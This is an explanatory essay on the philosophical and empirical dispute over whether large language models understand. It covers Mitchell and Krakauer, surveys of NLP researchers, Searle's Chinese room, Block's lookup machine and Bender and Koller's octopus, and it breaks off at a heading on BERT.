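# Whether pattern-based understanding could be superior to human understanding, and why the word is disputed for machines

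## What "understanding" means and what the dispute is about

Computer programs that learn from data can now hold a conversation, translate between languages, beat any human at chess and predict the shapes of proteins. Their competence rests mostly on a very large number of statistical regularities extracted from examples, rather than on instructions that someone wrote. But people have usually reserved the word "understanding" for a grasp of how the parts of a thing depend on one another and why it behaves as it does. Whether the word applies to pattern-based competence at all is a separate question from whether that competence might be better than what humans have.

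Mitchell and Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, raise both questions in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (preprint 2022; *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). They distinguish two kinds of mental model, one built from statistical correlations and the other from knowledge of what causes what, and they illustrate the causal kind with astronomy. Ptolemy reproduced the motions of the planets by setting circles upon circles. Kepler replaced the circles with one ellipse per planet, and Newton derived the ellipses from a single law of gravity. The account became shorter and explained more of why the planets move as they do. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as needing little data, using parsimonious models, making causal dependencies clear and including a strong intuition for mechanism. A system that has processed a large part of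 the web and stores the result in hundreds of billions of numbers looks like the opposite, at least in data and parsimony.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the results, and passes a new list to the next layer. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. To train the network, a program runs an example through it, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which way to change each weight to shrink the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. After millions or billions of repetitions, the errors are small. Whatever regularities helped reduce the error are now spread across the weights, and the network follows rules that no programmer chose.

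A large language model (LLM) is a network of this kind trained to predict a hidden piece of text, usually the next word, from the surrounding text. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and Google's PaLM had 540 billion. Mitchell and Krakauer call an LLM a "complex statistical model" of how words and phrases correlate, and add that its inner workings are largely opaque even to its developers.

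The fact that a network was made by fitting statistics does not show that it contains only statistics. It was trained to predict the next word, but we can infer little from that objective about the mechanism that training produced. Keller (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attributes the supposed gulf between statistical systems and genuine understanding to misconceptions about optimization. Keller concludes only that the training method cannot by itself settle whether LLMs think as people do.

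### The questions Mitchell and Krakauer asked

Until a few years ago, AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Face-recognition software, for example, contained no information that faces are parts of bodies. That agreement ended with LLMs. Some researchers argued from the quality of the models' text and their scores on language comprehension tests that they captured important aspects of meaning. Others replied that the models had learned the form of language without the meaning. In their view, a person knows what a tickle is because a person has a body, whereas an LLM can only relate the word to other words. These sceptics think people who are impressed by LLMs have fallen for the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a machine with understanding when its language seems even slightly humanlike. The effect is named after a 1960s chatbot that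 fooled people despite being very simple.

Mitchell and Krakauer sort the disagreement into three possibilities:

- Talk of understanding in LLMs is a category error. The models are the wrong kind of thing, as a library is the wrong kind of thing to understand its books.
- The models do form something like the concept-based mental models of humans, even without physical experience, and larger models may form better ones.
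- The models form no such concepts, but correlation on a vast scale gives them abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding, or abilities that humans cannot reach.

More than one of these could apply to the same network. It might form something like a concept of number and still answer questions about tickling from word association alone, which is a reason to ask whether it understands one domain at a time.

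If a system predicts better than any human by exploiting correlations, Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" or the solutions "shortcuts". They suggest such prediction may be "a novel form of 'understanding'", and name two candidates from the company DeepMind, the chess program AlphaZero and the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

The "perhaps" and the inner quotation marks are Mitchell and Krakauer's own, and both qualify the suggestion. The suggestion is partly about naming, which has no effect on how good AlphaFold's predictions are, but they attach a claim to it that could turn out to be false. They compare kinds of understanding to species adapted to different environments. Statistical systems should do better on problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge and put performance at a premium, while human intelligence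 should do better where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) ends with a milder version of this idea, allowing that LLMs may understand language "in their own ways".

### What researchers have said when asked

Mitchell and Krakauer cite a survey as evidence of the split among people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs for handling human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". 51% said yes and 49% said no. Mitchell and Krakauer report 480 respondents, which is the number who completed the survey, but the percentages come from the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers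 in the field's main venues.

Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other sensory data, so for many respondents the obstacle was training on text alone. On the text-only question, 61% of respondents in the United States said yes, compared with 31% in Europe. Both groups read the same literature, so a gap that large looks more like a disagreement about what "understand" means than about what the models do. The survey allowed for such a disagreement, because Michael and colleagues deliberately left the word undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use it.

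In a newer survey with a different question, run between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*) gave 303 researchers a list of abilities and asked which ones current LLM-based systems lack. Only 36% ticked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change since 2022. They may be right, but leaving a box unticked is weak evidence that someone believes the systems have that ability. On the same list, 47% left embodiment (a physical situation in the world) unticked, although ChatGPT plainly lacks it. Also, only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems are intelligent.

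The dispute arises partly because the professions use different definitions. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists on the related question of whether LLMs know anything, and traced much of the disagreement to respondents' different definitions of knowledge. The computer scientist Keyon Vafa says in Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would even mean for something to understand, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided".

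### Systems, targets and four things one might require

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues, who include a cognitive scientist, a philosopher, a computer scientist and a psychologist, map the available definitions of understanding without defending one of their own. Such a map helps if people disagree because they mean different things by the word.

They treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, so that every claim has the form "S understands T" and must specify both. S could be LLMs as a class, one particular trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person who prompts it. T could be English syntax, the meanings of words, falling bodies or a grieving friend. For humans, S might likewise be one person, a person with pencil and paper, or the whole scientific community. Comparing an LLM that has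 a search engine with a human who lacks one is not a comparison of two kinds of understanding.

There are two core accounts of the relation between a system and what it understands. On a model-based account, understanding depends on the system having internal representations or procedures that preserve the structure of the target. On an ability-based account, it depends on what the system can do, such as predict, solve problems, or answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions. The standard difficulty for the model-based account is that inner structure seems not to be enough. A student's brain might encode Newton's law perfectly while the student keeps misapplying it, and most people would hesitate to say that this student understands gravitation. The standard difficulty for the ability-based account is that abilities extend to cases an examiner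 hasn't observed, so the examiner has to guess how far they extend.

Either account can take on further requirements. Under an etiological requirement, the model or ability must have come about through the right causal contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never dealt with Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on the system's history, because nothing else differs. The philosopher Cheryl Chen makes a related demand in the Harvard article when she says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world".

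A phenomenological requirement makes conscious experience necessary for understanding. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not experienced it, even if she can define the word. This requirement is the hardest to apply because there is no accepted way to measure experience. Writers on AI mostly bring it up either to deny that machines understand or to reject the requirement itself.

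### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues test the accounts on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measured falls and returns the matching entry. On a certain test it gets 83% of the answers right. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. That gives 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. Real objects fall through air, which slows them, and the formula leaves air out. On the same test EQUATION therefore scores only 76%. Which of the two understands falling objects better?

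On a model-based account, the answer is EQUATION, despite its lower score. Its formula represents how distance depends on time, so that doubling the time quadruples the distance. Someone who plots the entries in LOOK-UP's table may well see that pattern, but nothing in the program represents it. The formula also includes gravity as a variable, so with the Moon's value of about 1.6 it gives 3.2 metres for a two-second fall. The table has no way to take in a "what if" question like this.

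An ability-based account can favour either program, depending on which abilities count. If the ability is scoring well on the test, LOOK-UP is ahead by seven points. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, a question about 2.5 seconds gets an answer of 30.6 metres from EQUATION and none from LOOK-UP. If all of LOOK-UP's failures on the original test were times missing from its table, then 83 of every 100 questions matched an entry, and a new test with only 50 matches per 100 would lower its score to 50% with no change to the program. EQUATION's errors come from air resistance, so its score need not change much. The ranking therefore depends on which questions the examiner chooses. For this reason, people who hold ability-based accounts usually emphasize generalization, meaning success on cases the system has not met before, and by that standard they too favour EQUATION.

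The programs' histories complicate the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct causal tie to real falling objects, including the effects of air, and one might credit it with understanding falls of that sort in that setting, though not with understanding gravity. The example specifies no history for EQUATION, so two people who silently assume different histories will reach different verdicts. Appealing to experience therefore doesn't readily decide between the two programs.

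### Why a test score may be evidence and nothing more

Two scientists could agree on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION and still disagree about which understands more, because one defines understanding as what the score measures and the other treats the score as evidence of something further. Chen and colleagues think much of the dispute over AI is of this kind, and that the two sides will keep misunderstanding each other until they say which meaning they intend.

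The way AI researchers use reasoning benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) suggests that, whatever they say, most of them treat scores as signs of an ability that extends to questions not on the test. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that any interesting subject covers too many questions, often infinitely many, for an examiner to ask them all. So even if understanding is nothing but the ability to answer such questions, a benchmark can only test a sample of it.

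Whether the sample is good depends on who takes the test. A high mark in the bar exam is fair evidence that a law graduate understands law, because people who can answer those questions have generally learned a lot else along the way. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth, but it had no experience of legal practice and may lack the ability to generalize that the exam measures in humans, so we need other evidence to infer understanding from its mark. Developers also optimize their systems for the popular benchmarks, which weakens the scores as evidence. A test may also contain shortcuts, which are regularities that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that any test might contain them for very large models.

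A defender of the ability-based view can reply that no finite table can hold an answer for every possible time of fall. If a program keeps succeeding as the examiner adds new cases, it must contain something that does what the formula does, whether or not anyone can find it. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two core accounts might converge in practice for this reason. But success on new cases shows only that the program contains something that does what the formula does *over the range tested*. A smooth curve drawn through the measurements would also succeed over that range, but it would fail for a fall on the Moon.

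### Competence without comprehension

Critics of AI often use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which means doing something well without understanding why it works. Termites build ventilated mounds, though no termite has a plan of the mound or any idea of ventilation. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without knowing what a number is. Dennett's biggest example was natural selection, which designs wings and eyes without comprehending anything.

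The phrase "competence without comprehension" readily describes a system like LOOK-UP. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it also describes a superhuman predictor, or whether such a predictor has a nonhuman form of understanding, as they suggest. Dennett himself drew no sharp line between competence and comprehension. He held that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, in humans as elsewhere. On his view, once one has listed everything a system can do, there is no further question of whether it comprehends. Anyone who uses the phrase to deny that machines understand needs to say what else understanding requires. The candidates already described are the right inner model, the right history, and conscious experience.

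### What "superior" could mean

A claim that one kind of understanding is better than another makes sense only if understanding comes in degrees. Most philosophers think it does. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around. In a classroom, this counts as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but in an astrophysics seminar it does not. An undergraduate who meets the seminar's standard may still fall short of the one set by a panel of experts. The standard rises across these settings even though each person's grasp of the subject stays the same.

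Wei builds a formal logic on this, with one formula for "agent i understands why φ at level n" and another for "i understands why φ better than j", where φ is a particular fact. The comparison is always relative to φ, so "i understands better than j" on its own is not a sentence of the language. The logic also does not determine what makes one standard higher than another, so someone has to decide that from outside. The criterion could be how specific the explanation is, how well it fits with the rest of what the agent knows, or how well it holds up when circumstances change.

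Six yardsticks cover most of what people have had in mind. The right-hand column applies them to the two programs for falling objects.

| Yardstick | Meaning | LOOK-UP and EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answers are right on the cases at hand | LOOK-UP leads, 83% to 76% |
| Scope | How wide a range of questions the competence covers | EQUATION: any time of fall, against a finite list |
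| Transfer | Success on cases unlike those the system learned from | EQUATION, wherever air matters little |
| Economy | How few data and how small a model the competence needs | EQUATION: one line and one constant |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives changes that ought not to matter | Unclear: a slight change in the time asked about defeats LOOK-UP, while thick air misleads EQUATION |
| Ability to explain | Whether the system can give reasons that others can use | Neither gives reasons, but a person can read and teach the formula |

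Accuracy seems the least disputable of these, but philosophers disagree about whether more accuracy always means more understanding. Science uses many idealizations, such as the frictionless plane, that are false but help people understand. Some philosophers conclude that understanding does not require truth. Others reply that the false part of an idealization is not what helps. EQUATION, for example, is less accurate because it omits air, but the omission also makes the role of gravity easy to see.

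Economy has long been associated with understanding. On one view, understanding is a kind of compression, a compact representation from which one can recover many facts. Chen and colleagues cite a related idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that a model with Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. Wei's logic penalizes explanations that gain coverage by listing alternatives. Suppose that a forest fire may have started from lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line. The explanation "one of these four" can be given whichever it was, but it is worth less than one that names the cause. Wei therefore grades the combined explanation strictly below its lowest-graded part, provided every part has a positive grade.

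The ability to explain connects several of the other criteria. According to *Understanding Understanding*, an answer that comes with an explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody asked. An explanation also lets someone else check the answer and gain the understanding. But this criterion, like economy, comes from a description of how humans understand, so a critic could fairly object that judging by parsimony and teachability favours humans. Judging only by accuracy and scope is open to the opposite objection, because a machine with a vast memory starts with an advantage.

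A system that beat humans on all six would be superior however they were weighted. If the results are mixed, whether the system is superior depends on what the understanding is for. Chen and colleagues observe that performance may be all that matters in a tool, that the inner model matters more when people study a chess program to learn how it wins, and that history and experience may matter in a therapist.

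## The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. Forty years later the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to imitate people by listening in on their telegraph cable. Most conceptual arguments against saying that machines understand go back to one of these stories. Searle denies that a machine would understand even if it performed perfectly. Bender and Koller also predict that the machine would fail, and that prediction can be tested.

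### The man in the room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the program literally understood the story.

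In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself doing the work of Schank's program, which answers questions about stories. He sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he sees only as squiggles, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. He does not know that the symbols he receives include a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he returns are answers. With good enough rules, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. A computer running Schank's program has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese case, so Searle concludes that the computer understands nothing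 either.

Searle later put the argument as three premises, in a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* dates to 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols by shape (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents (semantics). Thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers, and philosophers call this property intentionality.
3. Form by itself does not amount to content and is not enough to produce it.

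It follows that no program is enough, by itself, to produce a mind. The room supports the premise about form and content, because the man has all the form a program could supply and still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

Searle thought machines could think, since he considered brains to be machines. He expected that an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain would understand too, perhaps even one with a different chemistry. He denied only that running the right program could be what makes something understand. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English well, French less well and German even less. But he wrote that the computer's understanding "is zero" rather than partial like his understanding of German.

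Some critics reject Searle's premise that programs are purely formal, because a running computer is a physical process with effects in the world. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning with a recipe: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle could accept the comparison, because a cake's crumbliness comes from flour and butter as well as the recipe, and he thought a mind also depends on its ingredients. The two sides then disagree about whether understanding depends on ingredients, as crumbliness does, or can be the same in different materials, as a game of chess is on a wooden board or a screen.

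### Replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still would not know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

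The computer scientist John McCarthy disputed this answer within months, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy agreed that Hyde does not understand Chinese but held that Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. The philosopher David Cole later pointed out that if someone outside asks in Chinese how tall "you" are or what you had for breakfast, the reply will not give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. Searle's memories and beliefs play no part in the answers, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that whatever produces them does not understand it.

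Searle's inference from the man to the system inside him also has a gap, because a person can contain something with an ability that the person lacks. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of brain modules that solve tensor equations so that someone can catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one on paper. The man's ignorance of Chinese therefore leaves open whether the program he has memorized understands it. Searle complained, with some justice, that his critics had no grounds for saying it does except the quality of the answers.

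The Chinese room argument also relies on an intuition about something nobody could do. Searle meant it to cover any program, so the rule book could list the 175 billion weights of GPT-3. To produce one word, the man would have to do roughly one multiplication per weight, which would take about 5,500 years at one per second without sleep. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the room to a dark room in which someone waves a magnet. The moving magnet makes electromagnetic waves, which are what light consists of, yet the room stays dark. The psychologist Steven Pinker explains that the waves are too slow for anyone to see as light, and that Searle has likewise slowed computation until nobody would recognize it as understanding. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, replies that speed is irrelevant, since meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster would not show that humans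 understand nothing. He seems right, but the magnet example is still a good reason not to rely on how a slow process looks from inside the room.

Other critics grant that the room does not understand and propose to change it. They say that if the computer were inside a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would connect with the things they stand for. Searle replies that the camera only sends the man more symbols. The man does not know that some of them come from a camera, or that some of those he passes back move the robot's arms. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link would fail.

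Searle says that a program copying every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain still would not understand Chinese, and he imagines the man in the room working a network of water pipes in the same pattern. Zenon Pylyshyn described the hardest case for Searle in 1980. Surgeons replace the speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and the speaker goes on talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn pointed out that, on Searle's view, the speaker would at some stage stop meaning anything by the words, and no listener could tell when. Searle can accept this, but then nothing anyone says or does could ever be evidence that they mean anything by their words.

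### A machine that looks up its replies

Searle's argument concerns programs, while *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the idea that behaving intelligently in conversation is enough for being intelligent. The best-known form of that idea is Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block first strengthens the test by requiring sensible replies to whatever anyone *might* type, so that the result doesn't depend on how clever or gullible the judge is.

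Suppose programmers write out every possible one-hour conversation in which one party talks sensibly, and store them all in a machine. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far. This extends LOOK-UP, the table of falling objects, to conversation. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but the programmers did all the thinking.

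Block concludes that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible conversation while only one of them is intelligent, because of how each produces its replies. Searle's room cannot show this, since Searle rejects all programs alike. Block's argument allows for intelligent computers. He imagines Martians who talk and trade with humans but process information quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. Intelligence depends on whether the inner process could count as thinking, and researchers can investigate that in an actual machine.

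Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour shows this without appeal to its inner processes. The machine only repeats the answers its programmers gave it, like a suitor reciting lines that a friend whispers to him. On this view, behaviour includes where the words come from, which Block would treat as part of the process.

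LLMs cannot be machines of Block's kind, because there are too many sensible conversations to store. If a speaker has on average ten sensible choices for each next word, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 500 words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This does not weaken Block's argument, which requires only that his machine be logically possible. But a model with a few hundred billion weights that replies sensibly to new remarks must compute most of its replies in some more compact way, even if it has memorized some passages.

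### The octopus

Searle takes for granted that someone could handle Chinese symbols well enough to pass for a native speaker. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, question whether a system could *learn* to do so from symbols alone. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.)

They call the observable side of language its form: marks on a page, bytes, movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation

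M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Each member of M pairs an expression e with an intent i, and to understand is to recover i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", e is the sentence and i is what the speaker wants done to a particular window. Intents concern things outside language, including abstract things like bank accounts. A collection of text contains the expressions without the intents. Bender and Koller therefore argue that a system trained only to predict text has too little to go on to learn M, however much text it processes.

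In the thought experiment that illustrates the argument, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding patterns. It learns to predict how B will reply to A, and notices which words occur in similar contexts. It has never seen the islands, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

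One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it is mostly social and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks B how it went. O does not know what rope or coconuts are, but the message resembles earlier ones about nails and mangos, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller, only because she supplies the meaning herself, as people do when they assume a message comes from someone with something to say.

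Finally, a bear attacks. A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer requires connecting words with sticks and bears, so O would give itself away here if A survived the attack. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

### What happened to the prediction

Bender and Koller claim that O does not understand, even while A is happy with its replies. They also claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because it cannot connect its words with the world. If such a system passed every test, the first claim could still be true, but the best evidence for it would be gone.

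Current chatbots advise A not to run from the bear, to back away slowly, and to keep the sticks for defence if it attacks. They can also suggest improvements to a coconut catapult. If the story is read as a forecast of what language models would be unable to say, it was wrong.

It is harder to say whether this refutes Bender and Koller's argument. O overheard two people chatting, whereas the models trained on a large part of the web, including advice from people who had met bears, so a good answer about bears may require less understanding than it seems to. Bender and Koller also defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. ChatGPT and its successors don't fit that definition, because developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, which carry some information about what the person asking wanted. Many models now learn from images too, but images can't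 fully explain the good advice, since ChatGPT could already give advice like this in 2022, when it took in only text.

The same problem affects a second example in the paper, a model trained only on Java code. The meaning of a program is what it does with its inputs, and Bender and Koller's model never sees a program run. But public code is full of tests that state what result a given input should produce. Human text in general also records a great deal about what lies outside it, and a learner can exploit that. Bender and Koller also do not say how sensitive a test of understanding must be, so a defender of their argument can always ask for a harder one.

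Bender still holds this view. She helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in 2021 and defended her position again in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds on the idea that the listener supplies the meaning. A person who makes a claim commits to it, so others can challenge it and the speaker has to answer for it if it proves false. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, only humans judge whether it is correct and bear responsibility for it. Fenoglio concludes that the system has no standing in the practice that gives words their meaning, however capable it becomes, though he leaves open whether future institutions could grant such standing. This is a good account of why nobody can hold a chatbot responsible for bad medical advice. It is less convincing as an account of understanding,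 because a toddler answers for very little but plainly understands some of what people say.

### Meaning without contact

Other replies dispute the definition of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to other concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the general idea with the kiwi. A system may represent kiwis by a state connected to "bird" and "flightless", with "flightless" connected in turn to "not" and "able to fly", and so on through a vast network. Reference, the link between a word and a thing, cannot be the whole of meaning, because "unicorn" has a meaning but refers to nothing. If roles matter, a model trained on text could acquire a good part of meaning, because text contains plenty of evidence about how concepts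 relate.

The usual worry is that a network of relations has no connection to the world. Such a network resembles a street map with the names removed. A crude map might fit many cities, but with enough detail it will fit only one, so detail does much to determine which city the map represents. Still, somebody who has never been to the city cannot use the map to walk to the station, and O is in the same position with coconuts.

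Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), defend the idea that a language model's words can refer to things in the world. They draw on the view, common in philosophy since the 1970s, that what a word refers to depends on its history and on the community that uses it. Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms, because he had picked it up from people whose use of it went back to the trees. The words in a model's training text have similar histories, so the model's words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote that text. If so, Bender and Koller's observation that O could not pick out a coconut does less to show that O's words don't refer, since Putnam would have failed the same test with elms. But Putnam also understood little about elms, so inherited reference would let a model's sentences be about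 elms and still leave open how well the model understands them.

The journalist Robert Wright goes further in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, arguing that the way LLMs work refutes Searle's argument. A model turns each word into a long list of numbers, like coordinates that give the word a position in a space. Wright gives a toy version with two dimensions, deadliness and speed. The rattlesnake is at (8, 3), the scorpion at (5, 2) and the tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion (a distance of about 3.2) than to the tiger (about 7.3). Real models use thousands of dimensions, which nobody labels in advance, and words with similar meanings end up close together. Wright concludes that LLMs do have semantics. He answers the objection that this only relates words to other words by saying that models with a camera can recognize an apple and say what to bake with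 it.

Neither point would have persuaded Searle. The man in the room could do arithmetic on these lists forever without learning that one of them stands for tigers, and Searle had already considered a camera in 1980. Wright's argument works only for someone willing to look for understanding in the system as a whole. Earlier defenders of the systems reply could point only to good answers, but Wright can point to a structure inside the machine that is organized by meaning and helps produce those answers. He also proposes defining understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. By that standard, he credits LLMs with some elements of understanding but not others, and he admits that too little is known about brains or models to say how many.

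Some philosophers also require that such a structure have the right kind of origin. Fred Dretske held that inner states have real content only if natural selection or learning gave them the function of carrying it, which would exclude Schank's hand-written script. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Wright compares training to evolution because both keep the changes in connections that improve performance. A trained network thus has at least the right sort of history. But training selected its states for predicting text, and it is disputable whether that also gives them the function of representing tigers.

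### Grounding by images, tools and robots

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a word, but will find only more Chinese words to look up. Harnad proposed tying some words directly to the ability to recognize things through the senses and building the rest out of those. A child who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and will then recognize a zebra on sight. A word like "justice" could get its meaning through long chains of other words, without its own contact with the world.

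Training on images supplies some of this. A model trained on both pictures and text can pick out the coconut, which O could not. But people chose what to record in those pictures, and nothing the model does during training changes what they show.

Tools connect words to things better in some domains than in others. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes systems that act, observe the effects and adjust what they do next. When such a system runs a program and gets an error from a real computer, it can use the error in its next attempt. This gives it as direct a connection to words like "file", "loop" and "crash" as most programmers have, but doesn't help connect "hamburger" to hamburgers. The textbook also covers models that combine vision, language and action, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into a robot's movements. A robot that can fetch a coconut on request,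 and try again after dropping it, clearly meets Harnad's demand that the word "coconut" be connected to actual coconuts.

Anyone who found Searle's answer to the robot reply convincing still has reason to, because every camera and motor exchanges data with the program as numbers. Harnad also came to think that grounding is not enough, arguing in 2012 that a robot with fully grounded symbols might still lack the feeling of understanding.

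### Tickles and other experiences

That is a different objection, though people often include it in the Chinese room argument without saying so. By 2010 Searle was describing his argument as a proof that programs are not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The 1980 paper mentions consciousness in passing, when Searle considers what artificial brains might produce, so Wright is wrong to claim that it never does. But Wright is right that the original argument does not depend on consciousness.

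The sceptics' example of the tickle involves more than a feeling. People laugh when others tickle them, can hardly tickle themselves, and may laugh while hating it. Someone born without a sense of touch could learn all this, explain it and use it to predict how children at a party will react to being tickled. But they would not know what a tickle feels like, and it is hard to see how text could teach them that. So experience seems necessary for understanding a feeling *as a feeling*, whether a tickle, the taste of coffee or the pain of a burn, but not for understanding the behaviour and physiology that go with it.

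Understanding arithmetic, grammar or planetary orbits does not require a particular inner experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but whose inner experience on hearing the question is that of understanding "10 and 14". If the person always calculates correctly, the odd experience hardly counts against their understanding of addition. The feeling of understanding is also unreliable. Students often feel they understand a proof until they try to reproduce it.

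Comforting a grieving friend lies in between. Having grieved probably helps a person see what to say. Testing a system's advice could show whether it can do as well after processing thousands of accounts of grief, without ever having grieved. However good the advice is, the friend may still want to hear from someone who has been through grief.

### What the objections rule out

Some of these objections would apply to any computer, whatever its abilities. Searle's applies to anything said to understand solely by running a program, but not to every possible machine. Fenoglio's applies to any system that isn't accountable for anything. Requiring conscious experience would exclude any machine without it.

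Bender and Koller's claim about meaning and the original version of the symbol grounding problem both concern systems trained on form alone. These objections weaken as models gain cameras, tools and bodies, though faster for some words than for others. Block's argument raises the empirical question of whether a given machine works out its replies or retrieves them. Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would be found out is also empirical, and it has done badly for the kinds of conversation they described.

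Only the prediction about the octopus implies that a machine would perform worse than a person. Searle and Block stipulate that their machines converse as well as people do, and they could have stipulated that the machines converse better. In the late 1940s Turing wrote a chess program for a human to carry out on paper, and the operator did not need to know the rules of chess. If the man in Searle's room had the instructions of a modern chess program instead of the Chinese rule book, and as many centuries as he needed, he would beat the world champion without knowing that he was playing a game. If Searle is right, nothing in the room would understand chess.

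## Tests of understanding that could be passed by word cues

Searle and Block could stipulate that their machines gave good answers, but researchers who study real machines have to test them. In 2019, researchers found that a program had scored well on a test of whether programs can follow an argument, even though it was not following the arguments.

### BERT and the unstated premise

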